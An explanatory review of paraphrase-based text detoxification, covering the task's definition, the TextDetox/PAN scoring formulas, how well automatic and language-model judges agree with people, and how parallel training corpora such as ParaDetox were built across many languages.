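# Rewriting model outputs by paraphrase: removing unwanted content while keeping the meaning

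## What a rewriting model is asked to do

A rewriting model, or rewriter, is given a finished text, called the source text, and asked to rewrite it without unwanted content, such as an insult, a slur or a slanted phrase, while keeping the rest of the meaning. The source text may come from a person or from another model. Most of the research is on detoxification, which means rewriting a rude, insulting or hateful text so that it is no longer toxic. The same approach can be applied to prejudiced statements and to the reasons a model gives for a judgment, but there is less evidence on these uses.

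A rewriting model is asked to paraphrase a text so that the unwanted content is removed and the rest of the meaning is kept. For example, a comment in an online argument reads "your types of examples are idiotic." If a platform blocks the comment, nobody sees the insult or the complaint about the examples, which may have been fair. If a program deletes only the rude word, it leaves "your types of examples are." Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*, trained a model on toxic sentences and polite versions written by people, and it rewrote the comment as "Your types of examples are not good," which keeps the criticism without the insult.

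Paraphrase can also go wrong, as when an older system in the same comparison turned the comment into "your types of examples are very interesting", which is polite and grammatical but close to the opposite of what the writer meant. On 200 test sentences, human judges found that deleting swear words gave a non-toxic, faithful and fluent result 21% of the time, compared with 76% for the model trained on human rewrites.

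### The three demands

Those judges were checking removal (the unwanted content is gone), meaning preservation (the rest of the meaning is kept) and fluency (the text reads naturally). Dale, Voronov and colleagues (2021), in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, put the task in formal terms. In slightly simplified notation, let x be the source text and y the rewrite. A function σ labels any text toxic or neutral, δ(x, y) measures from 0 to 1 how similar two texts are in meaning, and ψ(y) measures from 0 to 1 how fluent a text is. A toxic x has an acceptable rewrite y when

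σ(y) = neutral, δ(x, y) ≥ t_δ and ψ(y) ≥ t_ψ,

where t_δ and t_ψ are thresholds that depend on the purpose. Removal is all or nothing here, while the other two are matters of degree. Dale and colleagues did this on purpose: taking the toxicity out of a text always takes some of its meaning too, so a demand for perfect similarity would rule out every rewrite.

The definition doesn't settle which part of the meaning may be removed, so somebody has to decide before training starts whether anger, for example, is unwanted content or part of the message. TextDetox, a research initiative that covers 15 languages and has run several international competitions in the task, gives this model example: "What the hell are you doing, you absolute idiot? Get out of my sight!" becomes "What are you doing? Please leave." The rewrite removes the anger along with the insult, which other researchers would count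 as a loss. *Text Detoxification* (2025) asks for harmless language that preserves the writer's "original stance and intent", and a system for programming forums, described below, leaves a negative tone alone because users have a right to disagree.

A program can easily meet any one of the demands if it ignores the others. In the automatic tests of Logacheva and colleagues, copying the input unchanged scored 1.0 for meaning, 0.91 for fluency and 0.02 for removal. Retrieving a ready-made polite sentence on a similar subject scored 0.36 for meaning, 0.86 for fluency and 0.97 for removal. Printing a single harmless keyword satisfies only removal. Researchers therefore usually combine the three scores for each sentence before averaging over a test set.

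### The working parts

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. To write, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Dale and colleagues illustrate this with a rewrite of "cmon man, the article was complete trash!" After "Man, the article was a whole", the model in their example gives "trash" and "crap" a probability of 0.05 each, "mess" 0.03 and "hell" 0.01. Small differences like these at each step determine whether the result is rude.

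A rewriter has to base each choice on both the source text and the words it has already written. Many rewriters use an encoder-decoder model. The encoder turns the source text into a series of vectors, and the decoder, itself a language model, uses those vectors each time it chooses a token. A plain language model can do the same job if the source text comes before the rewrite, as it does when someone pastes a paragraph into a chatbot and asks for a more polite version.

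A paraphrase is a text that says roughly the same thing in other words, and a paraphraser is a model trained to write paraphrases. Paraphrasing alone does not reliably detoxify text, because a good paraphrase of an insult is usually also insulting. When Dale and colleagues ran an ordinary paraphraser on toxic sentences, only 15% of the outputs were non-toxic.

Researchers generally use a toxicity classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, to separate toxic text from neutral text. The best known is Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit released in 2017. It returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Users must still choose a cut-off score. Logacheva and colleagues used their own classifier and counted a sentence as toxic if it scored above 0.8.

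The last ingredient is the parallel pair, a source text and an acceptable rewrite of it. *ParaDetox*, for example, pairs "so why would anyone believe this moron?" with "so why would anyone believe this person?" A model can learn the task directly from such pairs, but they rarely occur naturally, so people have to write them.

### Origins

In 2018 nobody had a collection of offensive posts paired with polite versions. Work on abusive posts mostly aimed to detect them, assuming the platform would then filter out the whole post. In *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi (2018) proposed translating the post into polite language instead. They argued that readers might want the message in a polite tone, and that a writer who saw a polite version next to a warning that their post was offensive might decide to post the polite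 one.

Their method came from style transfer, the task of changing a text's style while keeping its content. It was unsupervised, so it needed a set of offensive sentences and a set of inoffensive ones, but no matched pairs. An encoder-decoder was trained to rewrite offensive sentences as inoffensive ones, with a classifier providing a training signal on whether the style had changed. The system then translated each rewrite back into the offensive style and compared the result with the original. Content lost in the rewrite could not be recovered in the back-translation, so training penalised the model for losing it.

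A classifier judged more than 99% of the system's rewrites of Reddit and Twitter sentences inoffensive. This figure somewhat overstates the system's success, because the same classifier had sorted the original sentences into offensive and inoffensive. The model had learned to replace a certain swear word with "big" wherever it appeared, which produced "what a big circus this is" and the clumsy, still insulting "you're big pathetic."

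Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, went after the other weakness of the field, which was lost meaning. They asked people to compare the outputs of two leading systems with their inputs, on the task of making informal sentences formal or the reverse. Fewer than 25% of the outputs counted as paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues concluded that style transfer should be treated as paraphrasing from the start, and built a system in three steps:

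1. Run sentences in a given style through a paraphraser that varies its wording a lot, which washes out most of the style.
2. Train a second model to restore each original sentence from its washed-out paraphrase. This model learns to add the style.
3. To convert a new sentence, paraphrase it and then apply the restoring model for the style you want.

The system did far better than its predecessors on formality and on imitating Shakespeare. It worked poorly on toxicity. When Dale and colleagues tried it, only 29% of its outputs were non-toxic. They still used the paraphrase framing for one of their own detoxifiers, which they built around a paraphraser, explaining that a paraphraser is already designed to keep the meaning.

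### Where the rewriter stands

A rewriter can work on a person's draft before it is posted. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2026) presents such a system for programming forums like Stack Overflow. It detects an offensive comment, classifies the offence, highlights the offending words and offers alternatives for the writer to choose from. For the comment "Why the f***ing phantom downvote?", the suggestions include "Why the pointless phantom downvote?" This is milder, but "pointless" adds an accusation that was not in the original. A study with thirty users found the system easy to use and effective, which is encouraging, though the test was small.

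Larger experiments have tested the same idea in live arguments. Brigham Young University described one with more than 1,500 participants. Pairs with opposing views discussed gun control online, and an AI tool occasionally suggested a politer phrasing to one of them, who could adopt, modify or dismiss it. *Nudging Civility on Online Social Networks with Large Language Models* (t'Serstevens, Oschatz and colleagues, 2026) also examines how AI paraphrases affect onlookers, who make up most of the audience for any public quarrel. In all these designs, the rewriter is meant to change the tone but keep the disagreement.

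Dale and colleagues think a rewriter may suggest edits to people's messages but must never change them without consent. They are less strict about the second position, where the rewriter sits between a chatbot and its user. There it can clean up an answer automatically before anyone sees it, because this doesn't alter any person's speech.

The third place to use a rewriting model is on the text that will train a language model. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously racist and sexist board on the site 4chan. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of harmless conversations that Gemini had generated. They then trained a small model on the rewritten messages, and it correctly answered 92% of questions about facts from the originals. Gemini had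 also extracted the facts for these questions, so the 92% would not reflect any facts it missed in both rewriting and extraction.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tested how such rewriting affects a model trained on the rewritten text. They sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt from GPT2-XL, an old and fairly small model, and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Training on a rewritten corpus reduced that share from 42% to 18%. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) applies the idea to over 100 billion tokens, but its rewrites add explanations of why the harmful material is harmful, so they are not strictly paraphrases.

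### Blocking, refusing and retraining

Unlike rewriting a post, blocking or hiding it cannot misreport what the writer said. Hiding can also reduce how often people see offensive posts. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, with 100,000 users in each. In the second, the platform scored posts with Perspective as soon as they appeared and hid those scoring 0.70 or above from the feeds of half the users. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. None of thirteen other measures changed significantly, including how often people visited, how much they read and how many offensive posts they wrote.

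The filter spares readers the insult, but it also hides the rest of the post and does not improve the poster's behaviour. Grüning and Katsaros contrast this with an earlier trial on Twitter, in which a prompt to reconsider an offensive reply made users less likely to send it or to post offensive tweets later. A rewriter that suggests changes to a draft resembles that prompt, while one that silently altered published posts would be more like the filter, and there is little reason to expect it to change anyone's habits.

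Refusal is the equivalent for chatbots, because the user gets nothing. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate different ways of handling a doubtful request. A partial answer, with general information and no actionable detail, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People liked full compliance best, even when the scenario gave them a malicious motive, so the ratings don't measure safety. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that training GPT-5 to give safe partial answers made it substantially more helpful than a model trained to refuse, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends.

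In both of these, the model writes a different answer from scratch, so neither is rewriting. But they do show how much is lost when a model refuses. A rewriter can recover some of it when the problem is how an answer is phrased. Rephrasing doesn't help when the content itself is harmful, such as a recipe for a poison.

The remaining option is to retrain the generator so that it doesn't produce the unwanted content. This is the cleanest solution for the reader, because no second model can garble the answer, but it is expensive for the developer. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) also points out that the result may not transfer to another family of models or to a closed model that outsiders can reach only through its inputs and outputs. A rewriter can work with any of these models because it needs only the finished text.

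Filtering toxic text out of the training data can also make models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects, according to earlier work cited in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). In that paper's own experiments, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic by default, but less toxic once the researchers steered them away from toxicity. Rewriting the data keeps more of the information than filtering does, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that it takes up to roughly a third of the computation of a full training run, once per dataset.

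### Rude words and hostile claims

Much toxicity is explicit, meaning it comes from particular rude words, which tend to have neutral synonyms. Dale and colleagues relied on this in their detoxifiers. Implicit toxicity is hostility that a text states or implies without any rude word. Cheriyan and colleagues give an example from Stack Overflow: "Are you making your dog solve the problems for you ???" A list of swear words would not catch this comment, which has no obvious word to replace. Melnyk and colleagues warned in 2018 that their method would not work on ordinary words used offensively.

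The task also depends on whether the offence is in the wording or in the claim. In *ParaDetox*, one Reddit user called a ham sandwich "the good sh*t", and replacing the phrase with "good" loses almost nothing. Another sentence from the same project reads, "I've finally understood that wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists." The accusation is the message here, so using a softer word for "racists" changes the claim, and dropping the accusation leaves almost nothing.

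Logacheva and colleagues let their writers skip such sentences, and preferred to leave them out of the data. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which its compilers removed hate speech and attacks on groups before rewriting began, and kept sentences whose toxicity came from anger, sarcasm or frustration. These are sensible ways to get clean training pairs, but a model trained on the pairs gets mostly examples of bad language and few of prejudice, which can be polite.

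## How a rewrite is scored

People are the best judges of whether a rewrite is clean, faithful and readable, but they are slow and expensive. A developer comparing dozens of versions of a rewriter therefore usually scores them with programs and asks people to check a sample. The TextDetox contests of 2024 and 2025 are good examples because the organisers published their scoring formulas, and in 2024 they also paid native speakers to rate a sample of the outputs that the programs had scored.

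### A number for each demand

The removal score comes from a toxicity classifier. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024*, built theirs from XLM-R, a multilingual language model. They trained it on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral sentences in each of the contest's nine languages. The score is the probability the classifier assigns to a rewrite being neutral. This probability isn't quite the same as a measure of how rude the text is, so a mild insult that was common in the training data can score worse than a vicious one that never appeared there.

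For meaning, the organisers use LaBSE, a model that turns a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If u is the embedding of the source text and v that of the rewrite, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Here u · v means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. If each sentence were represented by only two numbers, the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) would score (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8, while identical sentences would score 1.

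Fluency has been the hardest of the three to measure. In 2024 the organisers used ChrF, a machine translation score based on the short runs of characters that a rewrite shares with a person's rewrite of the same sentence, called the reference. P is the share of the rewrite's runs found in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs found in the rewrite. The contest's version, ChrF1, is 2PR / (P + R), so P = 0.8 and R = 0.6 give 0.69.

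Measuring a rewrite's overlap with a human reference tests how closely it resembles one person's wording. *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), a contest page from the text-analysis competition series PAN, pairs "what a chicken cr*p excuse for a reason" with the reference "what a bad excuse for a reason." The rewrite "that is a very poor justification" is good English but shares little with the reference. Deleting the rude phrase leaves "what a excuse for a reason", which is ungrammatical but overlaps with the reference almost completely.

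For 2025 the organisers replaced ChrF with xCOMET, a model trained to rate translations. It takes the original, the translation and a reference translation as input and returns a score from 0 to 1. In detoxification, the toxic sentence is treated as the original and the rewrite as its translation. Because xCOMET compares all three texts, both bad grammar and lost meaning can lower the score, so the "fluency" score is partly a second score for meaning.

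### Why the scores multiply

The 2024 contest combined its three scores into this joint score:

J = (1/n) Σ removal(yᵢ) × cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) × ChrF1(yᵢ, rᵢ),

where xᵢ is a source text, yᵢ its rewrite, rᵢ the reference and n the number of test sentences. In the cosine, xᵢ and yᵢ stand for the embeddings.

Multiplying a rewrite's scores gives a low result if any one of them is low, whereas averaging lets high scores make up for a low one. With the scores that Logacheva and colleagues reported, copying the input unchanged would average 0.64 but have a product of only 0.02. Retrieving a ready-made polite sentence would average 0.73 and have a product of 0.30.

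The scores also need to be multiplied within each sentence before they are averaged over the test set. A rewriter might copy half of its inputs and replace the other half with a harmless remark about the weather, all in fluent sentences. Its removal and meaning scores would each average about 0.5, and multiplying these averages would give 0.25, even though none of its rewrites is acceptable. Multiplying within each sentence first correctly gives roughly zero every time.

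Multiplying scores makes the joint score of a good rewrite look low. Three scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.73, so a joint score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the rewrites are good. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. The geometric mean is still zero if any score is zero, but three scores of 0.9 give 0.9.

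### The 2025 formula

The revised joint score brings the reference into all three parts. For each sentence it is

fluency × (0.4 × similarity to the source + 0.6 × similarity to the reference) × removal.

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring method. The weights appear in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025), a report by one of the competing teams. A successful rewrite has to differ from its source, so the score also includes its similarity to the reference, which gives some idea of how much a person thought needed to change.

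The removal score now depends on how the rewrite compares with the source and the reference. The score is 0 if the classifier rates the rewrite more toxic than the source, and 1 if it rates the rewrite less toxic than the reference. Otherwise, the score is the classifier's probability. PAN compares the rewrite with the reference because even human rewrites may not be perfectly clean.

Suppose a rewrite has a fluency of 0.9, a similarity of 0.8 to the source and 0.9 to the reference, and a removal score of 0.95. The meaning score is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.86, and the joint score is 0.9 × 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.735. If the classifier had scored this rewrite as cleaner than the reference, the removal score would be 1 and the joint score would be 0.774.

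### A copy and a deletion

Two trivial programs illustrate how the formula scores outputs. The first returns the source text unchanged, so the output's similarity to the source is 1. If its similarity to the reference is 0.8, its fluency 0.9 and its probability of being neutral 0.05, the meaning part is 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88, and the joint score is 0.9 × 0.88 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04.

The second program deletes every word on a list of rude words. It turns "delete the page and sh*t up" into "delete the page and up", while the reference rewrite is "delete the page". If this output has the same similarity and removal scores as the good rewrite above but a fluency of 0.6, its joint score is 0.6 × 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.49, a third lower than the good rewrite's because of the broken grammar.

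The contests ran both programs. The table lists the programs' joint scores and those of the human references, averaged over nine languages. The scores in the last column come from a language model that the organisers trained to imitate human raters.

| | 2024 formula | 2024 human raters | 2025 formula | 2025 model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.126 | not rated | 0.475 | 0.432 |
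| Deletion of listed words | 0.302 | 0.560 | 0.536 | 0.558 |
| Human references | 0.608 | 0.851 | 0.854 | 0.822 |

The 2025 score for an unchanged copy is surprisingly high. The other two factors cannot exceed 1, so untouched toxic sentences must have had an average removal score of at least 0.475. Either the new classifier rated many of them neutral, or the contest's program calculated removal differently from the written rules. The second is possible because Dang and D'Elia give another version of the removal term, which averages the classifier's probability with a comparison against the references. A joint score of 0.5 in the 2025 contest is barely above the score for an unchanged copy, while in 2024 it would have been close to the best entry's score.

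### How people rate rewrites

For the human ratings of 2024, Dementieva and colleagues drew 100 toxic sentences per language and split the work into three tasks on a crowdsourcing site:

1. Raters saw the source text and the rewrite in random order and chose the more offensive one. Choosing the source gave the rewrite 1 point, choosing the rewrite gave 0, and "neither" gave 0.5.
2. Raters said whether the two texts had a similar sense, yes or no.
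3. Raters judged each text alone as intelligible and correct, partly so, or not. The rewrite got 1 point if it did at least as well as its source, and otherwise 0.

The joint score is again the product of the component scores. To take part, raters had to answer at least 65% of the questions correctly in a training round and an exam. The organisers banned raters who rushed through the pages and gave more weight to those who did well on questions with known answers.

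These rules are sensible but lenient. A rewrite that is still insulting gets full marks for removal if it is less insulting than the source. An unchanged copy, if raters judged it consistently, would get 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, so the strange 2025 scores for copying are at least in line with the human scale. Nearly every rewrite passes on fluency, because the source texts are social media posts with mistakes of their own. Of the 12,279 rated pairs that the organisers later used for training, 11,295 (92%) had the positive fluency mark, so the fluency test does little to separate good rewrites from bad ones.

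### Agreement between scores and people

Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) compared the automatic scores with these human ratings in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*. They used the outputs of 20 systems on 900 toxic inputs, 100 in each of nine languages. Two systems worked only in English and Russian, so there were 16,600 rated pairs. They then calculated each automatic score's correlation with the human one. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no such relation.

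ChrF measured fluency poorly. Its correlation with human ratings was zero or near zero in seven languages, including English, German, Spanish and Chinese. All the xCOMET models did better. However, ChrF measured meaning about as well as the embeddings did, perhaps because a rewrite that keeps the reference's words tends to keep its content.

PAN scores fluency with a compressed xCOMET model and tells contestants that models of this family showed "perfect correlation" with human fluency ratings, which is a large overstatement. In Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian, general-purpose language models agreed with human fluency ratings better than the compressed xCOMET model did. Dementieva and colleagues tested much the same language models for the 2025 contest and found no correlation above 0.35. xCOMET is better than ChrF, but automatic fluency scores are still weak.

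The relative removal rule matched human judgments better than the classifier's plain probability in every language but English. The weighted similarity did slightly better than comparison with the reference alone in English, Spanish and Ukrainian and slightly worse in five other languages, but most of the differences were insignificant. Of the three versions of the joint score, the old one had the lowest correlation with human judgments in all nine languages. The new one had the highest in five. In the other four, a product of only xCOMET and removal did slightly better, which fits the idea that xCOMET already covers meaning.

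Protasov also worked on the contest's new metrics, so the team was partly testing its own design on its own data. Some results did not carry over to an older Russian dataset. Nearly all the language models beat the removal rule on the contest's Russian sentences, but on the older dataset the rule beat both of the language models it was compared with.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a language model the questions that the human raters answered, with instructions that define what counts as the same meaning. Protasov and colleagues include two examples in their instructions. They accept "Why do you act so bad?" as a rendering of a question that compares someone's behaviour to an a**hole's, but they reject saying that a political party's members don't know their stuff as a rendering of calling the party a gang of idiots. Someone could reasonably disagree with either decision,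 and a model given different examples would give different scores.

At least one language model beat the classifier-based rule at judging removal in every language except Chinese, and GPT-4.1-mini was consistently strong. Results for judging meaning were mixed, with the embeddings ahead in five languages. Combining xCOMET with GPT-4.1-mini's removal judgments gave better joint scores in five languages, including English and Russian, but did worse on the older Russian dataset.

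Training a judge on human ratings helps more than using a bigger model. Dementieva and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on the 12,279 rated pairs and tested it on another 4,320. In most languages, its ratings of meaning and removal matched people's better than those of much larger models without this training. The highest correlations in their charts are still only around 0.6 for meaning and 0.7 for removal. The same training failed for fluency because so few examples were rated as not fluent that the model learned to answer "fluent" every time. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (LREC 2026), the published version of the nine-language study, also covers judges trained for the task.

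No system scored higher than the human references under the 2025 formula, but several did under the trained judge in English, Spanish, Russian, Ukrainian and Hebrew. Part of the reason is that a reference has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the formula gives it an advantage that no differently worded rewrite can have, however good. Human raters in 2024 had also preferred some systems to the references in English, Spanish and German. A score based on references is therefore least useful for evaluating the best rewriters.

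Mukherjee and colleagues checked this independently, using other systems and ratings. For English detoxification, a combination of the best previously used metrics had a correlation of −0.04 with people's overall judgments, while GPT-4 reached 0.65. Llama 3.1 8B without special training reached only 0.18, which suggests that the contest's judge succeeded because of the human ratings and not the underlying model. Fluency was hard to score here too, with no method exceeding a correlation of 0.16 for English detoxification.

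All these judges are models from early 2025 or before, and current models are much stronger, so the correlations probably understate what a good judge can do now. However, a better model can't fix ratings that barely distinguish one rewrite from another.

### Changed facts

A rewrite can be polite, fluent and very close to its source in wording but still be false. If "the damn council closed three libraries" becomes "the council closed thirty libraries", the classifier has no offensive language to detect, and the two sentences' embeddings may be almost the same.

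Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test for the metrics used to score rewrites. They made two rewrites of each source sentence. One changed the style and wording a lot but kept the content, while the other stayed closer to the original wording but contained a planted error. For example, they rewrote the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" as a cheerful version in which the Chinese president lunches with the Brazilian first lady. The set has 500 rewrites across six tasks, including 50 for detoxification, and three people rated each rewrite.

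On ordinary outputs from earlier studies, cosine similarity tracked human ratings of meaning about as well as a judge based on Llama 3 70B did, with average correlations of 0.62 and 0.64. On the new test, the judge's correlation rose to 0.82, while that of cosine similarity fell to 0.01. On the detoxification examples alone, the judge's correlation was 0.72 and that of cosine similarity was −0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The embeddings came from LaBSE, the model that the TextDetox contests use.

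Pauli and colleagues' explanation is that, in ordinary outputs, rewrites that preserve the content also tend to resemble their sources, so a similarity measure can score them correctly without detecting whether the content was preserved. Their test deliberately breaks this link, so 0.01 is close to a worst case and doesn't measure how often real rewriters change facts. The result does show that a high similarity score is no evidence that a rewrite kept the facts unchanged.

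They also propose a cheaper check than a large judge. A language model reads the source text and estimates how probable each token of the rewrite is under three different instructions: rewrite the sentence in the desired style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For a rewrite of n tokens, the score is

C = (1/n) Σ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat).

A token lowers the score substantially only if it is unlikely under all three instructions, like the "first" in "first lady". With an 8-billion-parameter model, the score reached a correlation of 0.57 on the test, well above every similarity measure but well below the 70-billion-parameter judge.

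### Scores as targets

The removal score is also less reliable if the rewriter was trained with the same classifier that grades it. Training then rewards any text the classifier accepts, including insults it misses, and the final score repeats those mistakes. The 2024 organisers released their classifier to everyone, and Dementieva and colleagues report that some teams tuned their systems to the metrics. One team used the classifier's output as the reward when training its model. Another, which came first on the automatic scores and second with human raters, generated several rewrites and kept the one that the contest's removal and similarity models scored highest.

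This doesn't always spoil the rewrites. The team that trained on the classifier's output got a human joint score of 0.889 in English, slightly above the 0.885 of the human references. But only human ratings could establish that, and the system human raters liked best overall ranked sixth on the automatic scores.

In 2025 Dang and D'Elia's system wrote three versions of each sentence, used the human reference to calculate each version's joint score, and submitted the one that scored highest. A rewriter in actual use has no reference, so these scores overstate how well it would do. In a fairer test, the system would choose a version without the reference, and a classifier not used to build the system would grade it.

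Even with a separate classifier, the human ratings would provide little evidence of whether the same scores can detect prejudice expressed in polite words, because PAN limits the contest to explicit toxicity.

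## Where the training pairs come from

A rewriter learns from the same kind of parallel pairs that the contests use for scoring. These pairs can come from paid writers, large paraphrase collections, translation, or language models. The source matters because a model trained on the pairs picks up the habits of whoever wrote them.

### The ParaDetox procedure

Logacheva and colleagues built the ParaDetox corpus on a crowdsourcing site, with no experts reviewing the rewrites. They took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and a set of comments that Jigsaw had released, and kept to sentences of 5 to 20 tokens because these are easier to rewrite. The work then went through three groups:

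1. Three workers received each sentence and rewrote it so that it kept its meaning but no longer sounded offensive. They could instead choose "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason, for example that removing the offence would change the meaning.
2. A second group saw the original next to the rewrite and said whether the two meant the same.
3. A third group saw only the rewrite and said whether it contained insults or swear words.

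Three to five workers answered each question in the two checks. Logacheva and colleagues combined the answers using a statistical method that gave more weight to workers who usually agreed with the others, and discarded any result with a confidence of 90% or less.

Writers earned money for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for a "can't rewrite" answer only if another worker agreed. The site banned writers who copied the input, typed fewer than three tokens or more than doubled the sentence's length. A page of five sentences paid two cents, so the sensible strategy was to make the smallest edit that would pass. Writers made 1.36 changes per sentence on average, although nobody had asked them to keep their edits small.

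Logacheva and colleagues released 11,939 toxic sentences with 19,766 rewrites and kept another 671 pairs for testing. The whole collection cost $811.55. The Jigsaw comments were the hardest to rewrite, and only 3,054 of the 7,000 produced a usable pair, compared with 4,947 from Reddit. Common swear words accounted for about 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences but only 3% of those to Jigsaw comments, so the procedure worked best on sentences with swearing to remove.

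BART, an encoder-decoder model, reached a joint score of 0.68 when trained on all of ParaDetox and 0.62 when trained on 1,000 of its pairs. These are automatic scores, but they suggest that a much smaller corpus can provide most of the benefit for languages where there is little money to collect pairs.

### Mining existing paraphrases

Logacheva and colleagues also looked for existing pairs in ParaNMT, a huge collection of English paraphrases produced by machine translation. Some of its pairs match a rude sentence with a clean one. They used a toxicity classifier to find these, and kept only pairs with an embedding similarity between 0.65 and 0.8. Less similar pairs were often not paraphrases, and in more similar pairs the sentences tended to be either both toxic or both clean.

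This left 500,000 candidates, about 1% of the collection. Crowd workers checked a random 6,000 of them for toxicity and meaning, and approved 1,393. Each approved pair cost about eight cents, roughly the same as a newly written one.

The mined pairs were also worse for training. Human judges accepted 50% of the rewrites from a model trained on them, compared with 76% for a model trained on ParaDetox. Corpus size doesn't fully explain the gap, because training on the 1,393 mined pairs gave an automatic joint score of 0.55, while training on 1,000 written pairs gave 0.62. Training on all 500,000 unchecked candidates gave 0.48, so human checking helped more than the extra data.

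### Fifteen languages

Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko (2024), in *MultiParaDetox*, repeated the procedure in Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. They machine-translated the instructions, had native speakers correct them and recruited workers who passed a language test. Ukrainian had no collection of posts labelled as toxic, so they searched tweets for words on a list of obscenities. The resulting sentences were easy to clean, and 2,122 of 2,700 were rewritten. In Spanish, where some of the material came from a hate speech dataset, 337 of 720 were rewritten. Native speakers checked 100 pairs per language and found fewer than 10% unsuitable.

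The TextDetox contests got their German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese pairs from small teams of native speakers instead of a crowd. Nine languages, including these five and English, had 1,000 pairs each. The 2025 contest used 400 of these for training and 600 for testing in each language. It also added 600 test pairs, but no training pairs, for each of six more languages, according to Dementieva and colleagues: Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English).

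The organisers told the writers for the six new languages to reword toxic phrases and delete them only as a last resort. How often earlier writers deleted had varied a lot between languages. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to compare each original with its rewrite and classify the changes. Deletions made up 60% of the changes in Spanish, 27% in English and 14% in Chinese.

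Rewording can keep meaning that deletion loses. One comment in the Italian set opens with "Ma che palle", a vulgar version of "what a pain", which the human rewrite changes to "Ma che noia", "what a bore". Deleting the rude word leaves "ma che", which is broken Italian and no longer a complaint. De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025) report in *DETOXIFY-IT* that all three writers had to agree on every rewrite. Even so, the human rewrites got an average removal score of 0.677 from Perspective, lower than the 0.740 for simply deleting listed words. A reworded complaint still sounds annoyed, and Perspective apparently scores some of that annoyance as toxicity.

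### Translated pairs

Contestants had no human training pairs for the six added languages, so some of them translated pairs from other languages. Dang and D'Elia translated all 3,600 training pairs into each of the six languages, which gave them 21,600 more pairs. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a larger set for Tatar, translated from Russian. The set contains the 38,380 pairs in which both translated sentences had an embedding similarity of at least 0.7 to their Russian originals.

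This filter can catch a translation that drops the subject of the sentence, but it may well accept one that leaves out the swearing. De Ruvo and colleagues chose simple translation models for their own tests because more advanced ones often soften toxic text. A rewriter trained on pairs with softened sources learns to make small changes to sentences that were already fairly polite.

Translated pairs seem to be a reasonable substitute for a very small human-written corpus but a poor one for a corpus of several thousand pairs. In *MultiParaDetox*, a model trained on human-written Ukrainian pairs had a joint score of 0.511, while one trained on pairs translated from English had 0.309. The gap was also large in Russian but small in Spanish, which had only a few hundred human-written pairs. When Dementieva and colleagues compared 400 human-written with 400 translated pairs per language, the average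 joint scores outside English were almost identical, at 0.28 and 0.27.

### Machine drafts in French and Hebrew

The people who made the French test set tried drafting the rewrites with language models, but they found biases in the drafts and went back to writing by hand. The contest overview doesn't describe the biases. One native speaker with a doctorate in computational linguistics wrote all 600 rewrites.

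Humans wrote all the text in the French set, but language models helped filter and evaluate it. Llama 3.1 70B first removed the comments it classified as impossible to detoxify, including about half of the most toxic ones from Reddit, which influenced the kinds of insult the set contains. After people rewrote the remaining comments, Qwen2.5 72B rated 96% of the results as not offensive at all and 24% as having lost some emotional intensity.

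The Hebrew team had a language model draft neutral versions of forum comments, following detailed instructions and two examples, and then had people correct the drafts. For the first 100 comments, two people revised the drafts independently and a third resolved the differences between their versions. For the other 500, one person produced the rewrite and another corrected it, though it isn't clear whether these also began as machine drafts. The team told its annotators to watch for drafts that softened too much, dropped important content, added information, used imprecise synonyms or left toxic words in.

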